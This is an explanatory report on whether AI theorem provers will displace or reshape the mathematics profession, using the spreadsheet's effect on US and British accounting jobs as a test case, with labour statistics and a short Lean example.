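# AI theorem provers and the spreadsheet: does automation displace expert professions or reshape them?

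## What is being compared when AI provers are likened to the spreadsheet?

An AI prover is an AI system that finds mathematical proofs. In little more than two years, provers went from high-school competition problems to some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Research mathematicians win posts and reputations largely by proving theorems, so many now ask whether the profession will last.

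The electronic spreadsheet took over the arithmetic of accounting after 1979, and the United States ended up with more accountants than before. This is a reason to hope that AI could also lead to more mathematicians. Whether that happens depends partly on how similar spreadsheets and AI provers are, so this section starts with what each does.

### Recalculating a grid and proving a statement

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, some holding numbers and others holding formulas that refer to other cells. If one cell holds the rent, another the wages and a third the formula for their sum, changing the rent immediately updates the sum and everything else that depends on the rent, such as profit and tax.

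In the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, the economics columnist Tim Harford describes how Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, watched a lecturer in 1978 rub out and rewrite a blackboard full of figures whenever one of them changed. Firms had the same trouble on paper, where one sheet fed into a larger one and a single correction could take hours. Bricklin and Bob Frankston put their program, VisiCalc, on sale in October 1979. It mostly saved the labour of accounting clerks, who record, add up and check financial entries, rather than that of accountants, who prepare, interpret and audit the accounts and advise on them.

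A proof is an argument showing that a mathematical statement follows from accepted starting points, called axioms. For example, *Maths in a Minute* (Watkins, 2025) proves with pen and paper that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for any whole numbers a and b. It multiplies out (a + b)(a + b) to get aa + ab + ba + bb, uses the rule that ba equals ab, and then collects terms. This proof covers every pair of whole numbers, whereas a spreadsheet could only test the pairs entered in it. With 3 and 5 in the cells, both sides come to 64, and a user could fill a million rows with other pairs and see them all agree without proving the statement for the rest.

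Written proofs leave out many steps. The usual textbook proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction takes a few lines, because any reader can see why a number that isn't even must be odd. A computer has to be given the reason. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) spelled out every step with help from an AI model, and the proof took about 140 lines of code.

The code was in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own language. A proof in that form is a formal proof, and mathematicians call the work of turning an ordinary proof into one formalization. The proof assistant that mathematicians have taken up most widely is Lean, which dates from 2013. In Lean, the statement about (a + b)² and its formal proof look like this:

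```
theorem square_of_sum (a b : ℤ) :
    (a + b)^2 = a^2 + 2*a*b + b^2 := by
  ring
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two arbitrary integers. The second line is the statement. Everything after `by` is the proof. Here that is one word, `ring`, which calls a ready-made procedure for this kind of algebraic rearrangement. The procedure comes with Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics built by Lean's users. If the statement had said 3ab instead of 2ab, Lean would have rejected the proof. But Lean does not check whether the statement is the one the author meant to write.

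Proof assistants check proofs, while provers find them. Programs that search for proofs go back nearly seventy years, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), and one old family still does well on problems that break into millions of cases. The new provers are mostly large language models, which produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. Kontorovich explains that this is an awkward way to do mathematics because a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 0.004% chance of getting through a thousand steps without a mistake. Models have become far more reliable since he wrote, but he objects to any error rate above zero, because a reader who can't tell which papers are wrong has to check them all.

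Kontorovich's remedy is to make the two kinds of program work together. One AI agent splits an ordinary proof into small claims. A second writes each claim in Lean with the keyword `sorry` in place of a proof, so that Lean accepts it for now. A third, the prover, tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof that Lean accepts. A fourth handles the failures, either sending the claim back to be split further or asking a person for help. Kontorovich wanted this because mathematics was growing faster than its formal libraries, and in September 2025 he could not state most of the theorems he cared about in Lean. Mathlib had roughly 2 million lines then, and Alpöge's formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, fourteen months later, had 17 million.

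The spreadsheet comparison tends to hide that an AI prover doesn't usually find the proof a person would have found. VisiCalc gave the same total a clerk would have reached, so accountants lost nothing when they stopped adding by hand. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) looked at which earlier results a proof relies on, and found that AI runs resemble one another nearly twice as much as they resemble human proofs. The AI proofs tended to build up from basic tools where a person would cite a later, more established theorem. Kontorovich saw an early example when he gave AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, a claim that any specialist would regard as immediate. It found a proof that Lean accepted but even an expert could barely follow. He didn't mind because he already knew the claim was true, but he might have minded more if nobody had yet understood the theorem.

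### The comparison as an argument

No mathematician or economist seems to have published a careful argument that provers will do to mathematics what spreadsheets did to accounting. The reasoning comes from general writing about automation, such as Harford's BBC article. In this view, machines rarely take over whole jobs. They take over the parts that are easy to automate, the output gets cheaper, demand rises, and the people who remain do work that needs more judgment.

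1. The machine takes over the laborious part of the work. In accounting this was recalculation, and in mathematics it would be finding and checking proofs. But proving a hard theorem takes years of training, and adding up a column does not. Which parts of a mathematician's work have machines taken over, the drudgery or the skill?

2. The output gets cheaper. A firm with a spreadsheet could work out ten versions of a budget for little more than the price of one. Proofs may be cheap to produce and still expensive to use. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, says in Patel's interview *Terence Tao* that AI has made ideas almost free but that this "doesn't create abundance by itself", since somebody still has to verify and evaluate them. So the relevant price includes whatever a machine-checked proof leaves for people to judge.

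3. People ask for more, and for enough more to make up for the labour saved. If a proof comes to need a tenth of the human hours it once did, the world has to want more than ten times as many proofs before mathematicians have more to do. Finance did have that kind of appetite for numbers, and Harford points to jobs built on exploring numerical scenarios that barely existed before 1979. If proofs become cheap, who will want more of them, and who will pay?

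4. The experts move to judgment. This needs there to be enough judging to fill their time, and it needs the machines not to get good at judging too. Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the second worry is confused. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that a machine can help people explore questions but cannot decide which ones matter to them. That may be right, and it still doesn't settle how many people a university will employ to do the deciding.

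5. So the profession grows. Here a lot depends on who belongs to it. Harford repeats an estimate of 600,000 more accountants in the US since 1980 and 400,000 fewer accounting clerks, and anyone who counts only the first group gets a happier story. What the spreadsheet did to accounting jobs is therefore a question in its own right, and so is the more general one of when automation shrinks a profession and when it enlarges it.

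The third step looks the shakiest because it concerns what everybody else wants, while the other steps concern what machines and mathematicians can do. One can also reach the conclusion without it. Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon, predicts a "tsunami of skilled jobs" in every field, including mathematics. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) argues that people will have to stay in charge of AI systems wherever those systems act, and that this takes experts. He doesn't expect the world to want more theorems. If he is right, the profession will grow, but accounting is not evidence for his prediction, since accountants weren't hired to keep Excel under control.

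### The comparisons mathematicians make

Mathematicians who write about AI tend to compare it to machines other than the spreadsheet, and each comparison implies its own forecast. Jeremy Avigad, who works on formalization at Carnegie Mellon, compares proof assistants to word processors. Johndrow reports his reasoning in *From Proof to Program*: Lean helps to digitize mathematics much as word processors helped to digitize ordinary language. The comparison is modest and fairly safe, because a word processor doesn't write the letter for its user. It fits Lean well but is a poor fit for an AI prover, which writes the proof itself.

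Kontorovich compares AI provers to computer algebra systems, programs such as Mathematica that manipulate formulas. He uses them to check a long calculation once and then stops worrying about it, and he would like to do the same with chains of reasoning. Of all these comparisons, his is the closest to the spreadsheet, because the machine does the work in which a single slip can ruin the result, and the mathematician is still the one who uses that result.

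Tao has compared AI to cars arriving in towns built for people, horses and carriages. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* explains that the old roads are journals, conferences, mentoring and citations. People who work out proofs slowly also gain expertise, map the field and record instructive dead ends, whereas a fast AI proof gets from hypothesis to result without these benefits. Tao would build separate roads for the machines and plan them so that the old town stays walkable. His comparison concerns institutions and doesn't address how many mathematicians there will be. He has also compared mathematics to chess, which The Decoder's *Renowned mathematician Terence Tao envisions AI-powered "industrial-scale mathematics"* reports him saying still thrives even though computers beat every human. But chess thrives because people enjoy watching other people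 play, and it is doubtful that theorems could draw a similar audience.

The bleakest comparison, with the hand loom, comes from the group theorist Sarah Hart in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* (2026), written a week after OpenAI released 722 papers of AI mathematics. She adds that "computer" was once a human job title. But she argues that mathematics will escape the weavers' fate, just as painting survived the camera because painters did more than record likenesses. Mathematicians have also adopted machines before. In the late 1970s, two researchers in her field worked out by hand how a certain property behaved in groups (sets with extra algebraic structure) of size up to 12. A generation later, she and her students tested thousands of groups by machine, and the extra data let them prove more general theorems. In her view, better tools change which problems count as easy.

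Braverman's analogy with gold suggests the opposite outcome from the spreadsheet, although he doesn't use it to predict decline. If somebody invented alchemy at noon, he writes, the price of gold would collapse by dinner and nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating. He means that mathematicians may revise what they count as valuable once proofs are plentiful. But gold is also a good test case for the third step of the argument above. People wanted more arithmetic once it became easy, whereas plentiful gold would find some new uses but lose most of its appeal, which came from its rarity. It is hard to say how much of a theorem's worth has also come from rarity.

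Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, find that AI differs from its historical parallels. Earlier tools such as the internet, scientific computing and typesetting software changed research quickly, but in their view these tools mostly affected "secondary aspects of the profession", such as how results reach other people. The printing press likewise spread ideas without changing who had them. Modern AI can automate large parts of the creative process itself, which separates the finished product, such as a proof, from the thinking that used to be the only way to produce it.

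Hart's ladder suggests that the line isn't so clean, since a machine that tests thousands of groups already does some of the discovering. Still, Klowden and Tao's case has grown stronger since they wrote. They judged then that deep conjectures were beyond a fully autonomous AI, and most of the year's large results came afterwards. Their distinction also applies to accounting, where recalculation was a secondary part of an accountant's job but most of a clerk's. If proving is to mathematicians what adding up was to clerks, the spreadsheet is a precedent for displacement.

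Mathematics has no division like the one between clerks and accountants. The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* reports Tao saying that, until now, the same person has framed the problem, planned the attack, carried it out, checked it and written it up. So the kind of loss that fell on clerks and the kind of gain that went to accountants would both come to mathematicians. An individual mathematician might be better placed than a clerk was to move from one kind of work to the other, having done both all along, or the part of the job that paid for the rest might disappear.

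### Jobs, pay and the work itself

People who argue over whether AI will "replace" mathematicians are often answering different questions. Some are asking how many people will hold the job, others what it will pay or what the daily work will be. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász makes a related complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), that colleagues confuse their fear for their jobs, which he shares, with the question of what mathematical research is for.

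Economists distinguish displacement, the loss of human work when a machine takes over a task, from reshaping, in which the job survives with a different mix of tasks. Machines can take over many of a profession's tasks while employment holds steady. *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (Harris, 2025) notes that Microsoft's researchers included "mathematician" among the 40 jobs that generative AI was most likely to affect. Inclusion on that list means that mathematicians' work is likely to change, but it doesn't show whether employers will still be hiring them.

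The number of jobs in research mathematics depends less on a market than the number in accounting does. Braverman puts the whole US academic research community in mathematics at roughly 8,000 people and thinks outsiders seldom complain that it costs too much. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), written with Slava Gerovitch, Pavel Etingof of MIT compares mathematicians to a fire department, which a town maintains for emergencies it cannot foresee. The comparison supports funding mathematicians regardless of the demand for theorems, but it gives no reason to expect their number to grow as proofs become easier to produce.

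Pay gets the least attention, perhaps because part of a mathematician's reward is credit. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that mathematicians get no credit for a new definition, that explaining other people's work counts against them, and that the best posts go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. If AI made proofs easy to produce, this system of credit could collapse even if every mathematician kept their post and salary. Conversely, the profession could shrink by half while those who remained kept high salaries because good judgment is scarce.

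Etingof and Gerovitch expect problem solving to decline as professional output but survive as training, while mathematicians choose questions, interpret masses of AI results and correct errors in the existing literature. Hart, who has valued explanation and teaching for decades, is glad that colleagues have started to agree with her, but she doesn't think explaining AI proofs will become the whole job. Harford describes how some warehouses give workers an earpiece that breaks each trip to the shelves into the smallest possible instructions, so the job still exists but has lost its last interesting part. The spreadsheet, by contrast, took away the dull part of accountants' work. Mathematicians disagree about which part of their own work is dull, and many of them entered the subject to prove things.

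## What did the spreadsheet do to accounting jobs?

When VisiCalc went on sale in 1979, accounting clerks and accountants already had separate jobs but worked on the same books. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records every transaction in two accounts. If a shop spends $500 on stock, the clerk adds $500 to the stock account and takes $500 off the cash account. At the end of the month, somebody adds up all the debits and all the credits, a check called the trial balance. If the two totals differ, there is a mistake somewhere. A skilled bookkeeper could take the books that far alone, and then the accountant took over.

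Cooper and Taylor (2000), in *From Taylorism to Ms Taylor*, trace how this division of labour arose in Britain. In the mid-19th century, one clerk might follow an order from its arrival to the final payment and know the business well enough to notice when something looked odd. Nearly all clerks were men; the 1851 census found only 19 women. Larger firms split up the work, so that one person posted sales all day, another posted purchases, and neither saw the whole process. Historians whom Cooper and Taylor cite think the split between bookkeepers and qualified accountants was complete by the 1930s.

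Computers had also been replacing clerks for years before the spreadsheet. Large organizations used them for payrolls, bills and customers' accounts. One American bank installed electronic bookkeeping machines in the 1960s, and within 18 months its bookkeeping staff fell from 600 to 150, while its data-processing staff grew to 122.

Budgets and forecasts were still done on paper. Kestenbaum and Goldstein (2017) recall in *Episode 606* of Planet Money, an economics programme from the US broadcaster NPR, that a spreadsheet was a sheet of paper, or several taped together. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s, told Jacob Goldstein in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* that after any change he would erase and correct every column, add it up again and then add across. One change could take him a day. In Harford's version of the story, clerks do the erasing,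 but Sneider was an accountant and did it himself.

### The "what-if game"

Sneider saw a prototype of VisiCalc in his local computer shop and became its first registered owner. The program cost $99 and did in seconds what had taken him a day.

A client who wanted to see next year's profit at five possible prices and four staffing levels would have needed twenty versions of the budget. At a day for each change, Sneider would have spent about a month on them, and few clients would have paid for that. With VisiCalc the job would have taken an afternoon, most of it spent typing in the first version. So clients began to ask what would happen if they hired more people, charged a little less or borrowed more. Sneider called this the "what-if game". He was now selling advice on decisions, with the arithmetic included.

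In *Predicting AI job exposure*, Benedict Evans repeats Dan Bricklin's recollection that US certified public accountants used VisiCalc to finish month-long projects in a few days. Evans thinks the work changed in kind as well as quantity, and that although people still call themselves accountants, they are not just doing the 1970 job faster.

Some of the new demand bypassed accountants. Goldstein found doctors who used spreadsheets to work out anaesthesia and a casino that used one to decide where to put its slot machines. On Wall Street, bankers used them to test mergers. Anyone with a computer could now do these calculations without hiring an accountant like Sneider, which makes it harder to say how much of the new demand became work for accountants.

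Accounting software had existed for years, but in Harford's BBC account VisiCalc was the first with the modern grid, and people bought Apple II computers to run it. Lotus 1-2-3 soon overtook it, and by 1988 Microsoft's Excel was among the challengers to Lotus. Offices changed more slowly than the software market. Bandy, in *How the spreadsheet shaped the modern economy*, remembers making spreadsheets on paper as a trainee accountant in 1986, because the office had only terminals connected to a mainframe. Any effect on jobs should therefore have built up over a decade or more.

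### Checking the 400,000 and the 600,000

Harford attributes his two numbers, 400,000 fewer clerks and 600,000 more accountants, to Planet Money. In his *Financial Times* column, quoted in Memex's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*, he specifies, more exactly than on the BBC, that they cover the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch and that the jobs lost belonged to "book-keepers and accounting clerks".

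The numbers can't be traced back further than Planet Money. The web page for *Episode 606* doesn't contain them, and in the radio piece Goldstein says only that software replaced lots of bookkeepers and clerks while the number of accountants rose. Neither cites a statistical series. But the official counts are public, so we can check whether the numbers are roughly right.

*Occupational winners and losers* (Leon, 1982), an article by an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, estimates that there were 1,047,000 accountants and 1,904,000 bookkeepers in 1980. The estimates come from the Current Population Survey, the government's regular survey of households. From that starting point, if Planet Money is right, there should have been about 1.65 million accountants and 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks by around 2014.

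The figure for accountants holds up. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2003), which draws on the same survey, lists 1,105,000 accountants and auditors in 1983 and 1,702,000 in 2002. That gain of 597,000 had already occurred a dozen years before Planet Money looked at the data.

The estimated loss of clerk jobs depends on the source. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks*, there were about 1.5 million of these jobs in 2025, which fits a loss of 400,000 almost exactly. Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* gives a figure of 1,172,268 people in 2024, which would make the loss more than 700,000. Part of the gap may arise because the first source counts jobs and the second counts people, so a bookkeeper who works for two firms counts twice in the first.

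These years are also hard to compare with one another. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical CPS employment for 1983‐99*, the 2003 change in the survey's categories caused "a complete break in comparability". Leon's accountants include income tax advisers, and later definitions may not. Evans points out that "accountants and auditors" is a fairly stable category surrounded by unstable ones. "Billing, posting and calculating machine operator" was an official occupation for about a decade, and some of the people in it were probably doing work that clerks had done before. The 400,000 figure is therefore a reasonable estimate, but nobody has measured the decline precisely.

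The larger objection is that the raw numbers aren't adjusted for growth in the whole US workforce, which was 35% between 1983 and 2002. Accountants would have gained about 390,000 jobs at that rate, so only about 200,000 of the 600,000 they gained is growth beyond the average. The same correction makes the loss of clerk jobs larger. If the number of clerks had grown at that rate for 19 years from 1.9 million in 1980, there would have been nearly 2.6 million, a million more than the Bureau counts today.

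The field gained 600,000 accountants and lost 400,000 clerks, which added 200,000 jobs to a base of nearly 3 million, or about 7% in 35 years. That is slow growth, since the workforce of the whole economy grew five times as much in 19 years. The mix of jobs changed most. In 1980 there were almost two clerks for every accountant, and on Planet Money's figures there are now slightly fewer clerks than accountants.

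Accountants had also been multiplying before anybody owned a spreadsheet program.

| Year | Accountants | Per 1,000 workers | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 714,000 | 8.7 | Leon |
| 1980 | 1,047,000 | 10.8 | Leon |
| 1983 | 1,105,000 | 11.0 | U.S. Census Bureau |
| 2002 | 1,702,000 | 12.5 | U.S. Census Bureau |

In the eight years to 1980, the number of accountants grew by about 4.9% a year, against 2.2% for the whole workforce. From 1983 to 2002 it grew by about 2.3% a year, against 1.6%. The profession therefore outgrew the workforce by a wider margin before the spreadsheet than after it. This doesn't show that VisiCalc slowed the profession's growth, because 1970s growth might have faded anyway. But the table supports the claim that the spreadsheet took jobs from accountants about as well as it supports the opposite claim.

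### What else was going on

Leon, writing before spreadsheets could have had much effect, attributed the 1970s growth to businesses and individuals becoming more aware that they needed financial management. About 30% of the new accountants went to professional services, mainly accounting firms, and another 20% to manufacturing. The rest were spread across government, banking, wholesale trade and other industries. This pattern doesn't depend on easier recalculation, because an economy with more firms needs more sets of books whatever tools people use to keep them.

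Some demand for accountants comes from the law. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, publicly traded companies in the US must have certified public accountants sign the reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company has to buy this work whatever it costs, and has no reason to buy more when the price falls. Evans attributes one surge in the hiring of these accountants to new regulation, and he complains more generally that people read employment charts as if only technology had changed.

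Evans lists the technologies that clerks faced as calculating machines, punch cards, mainframes, databases, spreadsheets and the large systems that run a company's finances in one place. Ledger packages such as Sage and Pegasus directly do a clerk's main task, which was posting transactions and balancing the ledger. A spreadsheet is better suited to the accountant's budgets and forecasts. Ledger and payroll software therefore probably account for more of the lost clerk jobs than the spreadsheet does, although nearly every retelling attributes the losses to the spreadsheet.

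The dates point the same way. FRED's *Employed full time*, a yearly series in the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covers clerks with full-time wage or salary jobs. There were 1,112,000 of them in 2000 and 657,000 in 2019. That is a fall of 455,000, more than Planet Money's figure for the whole period, and it began when VisiCalc was already twenty years old. (The series had climbed back to 890,000 by 2025, which a simple story of automation doesn't predict either.)

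No study seems to have isolated the spreadsheet's effect on accounting jobs. To do so, an economist would need to know which firms adopted spreadsheets and when, then compare their hiring with that of similar firms that hadn't. Such records hardly exist for the 1980s. In 1986, two economists looked for much cruder data, yearly spending on office automation by industry, and couldn't find it. By the time good data on workplace software became available, nearly every office had Excel, so there was no comparison group left.

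### The clerks who kept their jobs

To study what employers wanted from clerks, Cooper and Taylor collected advertisements for accounting staff published in the *Glasgow Herald* from 1974 to 1996. They recorded the skills, age and pay specified in a representative sample of about a thousand. They excluded qualified accountants, so the sample covers bookkeepers, ledger clerks, cashiers and accounts assistants. They compared the advertisements across four periods of five or six years.

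The share of advertisers asking for computer experience rose from 6.7% in the first period to 66.3% in the last. Over the same years, the share who wanted somebody able to take the books to trial balance fell from 46.2% to 23%. Requests for double-entry experience rose in the early 1980s but fell overall, from 11.4% to 4.7%. The share who wanted people able to work on their own initiative fell from 11% in the 1970s to 3.9% in the 1990s. Demand for applicants over 35 fell from 12.3% to 3.1%. Cooper and Taylor think the people who lost most were mature women who knew one trade's books thoroughly.

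Their explanation is that once somebody had set up a package like Sage, a clerk needed almost no understanding of double entry to use it. "Experience" came to mean something narrower, such as two or three years of entering sales ledgers on a computer. The exceptions were small firms with too few invoices to divide up the work, such as a haulage contractor that was still advertising in 1993 for a bookkeeper with full knowledge of the manual system.

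The pattern is clear, but job advertisements are an imperfect record of the work. Employers may have stopped mentioning the trial balance because they took it for granted, just as Cooper and Taylor suspect that some had stopped mentioning computers by the 1990s. The sample covers a single city. Cooper and Taylor also start from a Marxist theory which predicts that managers will strip clerical work of its skill, so they were looking for this pattern.

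Cooper and Taylor report that advertised salaries rose by 31% between 1980 and 1996 while prices rose by 130%, which would mean that bookkeepers lost over two fifths of their real income. But they give an average salary of £8,334 for 1980, and elsewhere they say that skilled bookkeepers earned between £3,500 and £4,000 in 1979. Both figures can hardly be right. If the lower one is closer, advertised pay roughly kept up with prices, and real wages did not collapse.

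The widening pay gap between bookkeepers and accountants is better supported. In 1979 a qualified accountant earned about £5,000, not much more than a skilled bookkeeper. By the late 1990s qualified accountants earned about three times as much as bookkeepers. In London a newly qualified accountant could expect £33,000 and a bookkeeper about £10,000. The comparison is rough because it mixes places and levels of seniority, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the whole change.

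Computers had briefly made bookkeepers more valuable. In 1975, typical advertised salaries ran from £1,600 to £1,800, but employers who wanted some computing knowledge offered £2,300 to £2,700. Firms were running manual and computerized books side by side and needed people who understood both. The premium disappeared once firms finished the changeover.

Later American evidence looks more positive. NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022) summarizes a study by the economists Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe of 8 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. They sorted the software that employers mentioned into 69 categories, including spreadsheets, and examined firms that began listing software for office support jobs after previously listing none. Those firms raised their education requirements, sharply in the year of adoption and the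 next two years, and added tasks that are harder to computerize.

Dillender and Forsythe then compared local labour markets. Where office software spread more, employment in office support fell, and the wages of college-educated women in those jobs rose by over 3% on average. Within office support, the premium for a degree grew by about 5%, while demand for workers without one fell. Across all occupations in these places, the effect on jobs and wages was slightly positive. The study is much bigger than the Glasgow one and provides stronger evidence of causation. But it covers all office software and all office support, about thirty years after the spreadsheet appeared, so it can't show what VisiCalc did to bookkeepers.

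Cooper and Taylor found clerks losing skill, whereas Dillender and Forsythe found them gaining it. The two results may be compatible. Dillender and Forsythe studied firms around the time they adopted new software, the same stage at which the Glasgow employers paid extra for people who could handle the change. Cooper and Taylor's advertisements covered 23 years, so they could also see what happened later. The difference may also come from the software. A program that keeps the ledger leaves a clerk with typing, while a package of general office tools may leave room for other work.

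### What forecasters expected

In the mid-1980s, researchers predicted how office computers would affect clerical work, which included secretaries, typists, cashiers and bank tellers as well as bookkeepers. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University expected large job losses, as did David Roessner of Georgia Tech, who studied banking and insurance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected clerical jobs to grow at about the average rate.

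Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, reviewed these forecasts for a federal commission and sided with the optimists, finding "no persuasive evidence" that clerical jobs would decline significantly. They criticized Leontief and Duchin, and Roessner, mainly for assuming that office production would change radically while people bought the same amount. If computers made office work cheaper, Hunt and Hunt argued, prices would fall and customers would want more, perhaps including services nobody had thought of yet.

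The history of clerical work supported their view. The fuller book version of Hunt and Hunt's review shows that clerical workers rose from just under one in ten American employees in 1940 to one in five in 1980. People had feared for these jobs when mainframes arrived in the 1960s, but the number of jobs kept growing. The economy added about 4 million clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982. Hunt and Hunt attributed about 3 million of them to general economic growth and 600,000 to clerks working in fast-growing industries. At most 450,000 came from firms employing more clerks relative to other staff. That ratio fell in only a few industries, notably finance, and growth there added more than six times as many clerical jobs as the fall removed. Even the number of bookkeepers, whose work computers had been doing since the 1950s, grew slightly faster than the workforce during the 1970s, by 20.2%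 against 19.1%.

Hunt and Hunt's reasoning held up better than their forecast. They found it "extremely difficult to believe" that clerical work would grow much more slowly than other work over the next decade. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by major occupation and sex, 1983 and 2002 annual averages*, administrative support grew 11%, from 16.4 million workers to 18.2 million, while the whole workforce grew 35%. The group's share of all jobs fell from 16.3% to 13.3%. These figures span two decades, so clerical work may have done better in the first than in the second. The collapse that pessimists feared had not happened by 2002, but the long rise in clerical work's share of jobs was over. By the narrower definition in Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, office and administrative support fell from 12.7% of American workers in 1980 to 6.8%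 in 2022.

*The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* also offers a reason why personal computers didn't create clerical jobs the way typewriters had. Each typewriter needed a typist, and typists and secretaries grew from under 0.5% of workers in 1900 to 3% in 1950. Personal computers could store and rearrange information without a clerk for each step, so cheaper information no longer led to more clerical jobs.

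In 1986 the economists Hunt and Hunt made a careful case, based on forty years of data, that automation would not eliminate clerical jobs. They turned out to be wrong about bookkeepers. People now make the same argument about accountants, citing the spreadsheet as proof.

### Did the clerks become accountants?

The statistics can't confirm Harford's claim that the spreadsheet put hundreds of thousands of clerks out of work. An occupation can shrink by 400,000 over 35 years without a single dismissal if employers don't replace people who retire. Clerks in 2024 had an average age of 49, according to Data USA, which would fit an occupation that few young people enter. Some clerks certainly lost their jobs, as the bank's staff figures suggest, but nobody knows what share of the decline came from dismissals.

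The Washington Examiner opinion piece *What happened to all the file clerks?* asks whether the redundant clerks are still out on the street and answers "Nope", quoting the BBC article. That article compares the sizes of two occupations but doesn't follow individual clerks from one to the other.

The growing share of women in accounting may be a sign that bookkeepers moved into the profession. Women made up 38.7% of accountants and auditors in 1983 and 59.4% in 2002, according to the Census Bureau. The number of women rose by about 583,000 and the number of men by only 14,000, so women accounted for nearly all of the profession's growth. Bookkeeping clerks were also overwhelmingly women, and 86.5% still were in 2024. Perhaps many bookkeepers trained as accountants when ledgers moved onto computers.

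But women were entering accounting in large numbers before that. Leon found that they filled two thirds of the new accounting jobs between 1972 and 1980. In the same years their share of American lawyers rose from 4% to 13%, although law had no similar pool of clerks to draw on. Young women going straight from college into accounting could have produced the whole change. Cooper and Taylor describe the typical bookkeeper of the 1990s as a young woman with low pay and little prospect of promotion, which doesn't suggest that many bookkeepers became accountants.

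The 600,000 new accountants may be entirely different people from the 400,000 clerks, so they are no evidence that things worked out for the clerks. Finding out would take a study that followed a group of clerks from about 1980 and recorded what they were doing ten or twenty years later, and no such study of bookkeepers seems to exist.

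## Has accounting kept growing as its software improved?

Planet Money's comparison ends around 2014, and whether the number of accountants has grown since then depends on the source. Data USA's *Accountants & auditors* shows a fall of 11%, from 1,927,085 in 2014 to 1,714,965 in 2024. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts jobs and not people, shows a rise of 9% in three years, from 1,449,800 in 2021 (*Accountants and Auditors*, 2022) to 1,579,800 in 2024 (*Accountants and Auditors*, August 2025 edition). Part of that rise may be recovery from the pandemic. Some people who moved from preparing accounts to analysing them may also have started to call themselves financial analysts, which would lower Data USA's count without anybody losing work.

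Even the higher figure for 2024 is close to the 1,702,000 accountants that the Census Bureau counted in 2002. Total employment has grown a good deal since then, reaching 170.3 million jobs in 2025 according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). There are now about 10 accountants for every 1,000 jobs, compared with 12.5 for every 1,000 workers in 2002. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the number of accountants grew faster than the workforce for at least thirty years before 2002, and it no longer seems to.

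CPA Trendlines' *Outlook 2026* (2026) reported a more favorable figure, a record 1,163,600 jobs in the industry that sells accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services. That total includes all employees, from payroll clerks to receptionists. Only 23% of accountants, about 360,000 people, work in the industry, and they hold less than a third of its jobs. Offices of certified public accountants, where one would expect the profession to grow, had added 1,700 jobs in a year.

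### Software for people who aren't accountants

VisiCalc helped accountants prepare budgets faster. QuickBooks, which Intuit launched in 1992, was for small business owners who knew little accounting and wanted to keep their own books. *Business Software Adoption Through the Lens of Directed Technological Change* (Kim, Sutherland and Vetter, 2025) reports that QuickBooks had about three million customers by 2005 and an estimated 74% of its market. The simplest edition cost $99, the same as VisiCalc. One owner estimated that QuickBooks saved her ten hours a week.

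Accountants had worked some of those hours. In a 2004 survey by the American accountants' professional body, 58% of firms with revenue under $5 million had an outside accountant prepare their financial statements, compared with 14% of firms with revenue above $25 million. A small firm that bought QuickBooks could do without some or all of that service.

Kim and his co-authors studied why some firms bought accounting software years before others. They searched the résumés of 33 million people who had worked at 2.4 million private American firms for phrases such as "install QuickBooks" to estimate when each firm first used such software. They then counted the firms that began using it in each state each year. When accountants' hourly wages were a dollar higher, about 1.5% more firms adopted accounting software the following year.

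A boom could raise both wages and software purchases, so the researchers also looked for a cause of accountant scarcity that was unrelated to private firms' own plans. They used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set stricter reporting and audit rules for companies with publicly traded shares. Those companies and their auditors hired accountants away from private firms, which the Act didn't cover. The effect was largest in states with few accountants per public company. Accountants' wages rose most in those states, and private firms there adopted accounting software faster than private firms elsewhere. Adoption of antivirus software, which doesn't replace accountants, showed no such pattern.

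Economists call this directed technological change. When a kind of labour becomes scarce or expensive, firms look for machines that save it. This complicates any claim that software takes work from accountants, because some of the software did work that firms had struggled to find accountants for.

Kim and colleagues also found that accountants' résumés afterwards began to list more purchasing, strategic planning, cash flow management and cost accounting. Some firms started forecasting demand or managing their stock systematically for the first time. Hiring also became less concentrated in January, ahead of the busy season that follows the end of the financial year. As with the spreadsheet, these accountants moved from duller tasks to more interesting ones. But the results on tasks cover only firms that had accountants on staff, so they leave out outside accountants who lost clients to QuickBooks.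 They also don't measure the total number of accountants employed.

### Did software soften the demand for accountants?

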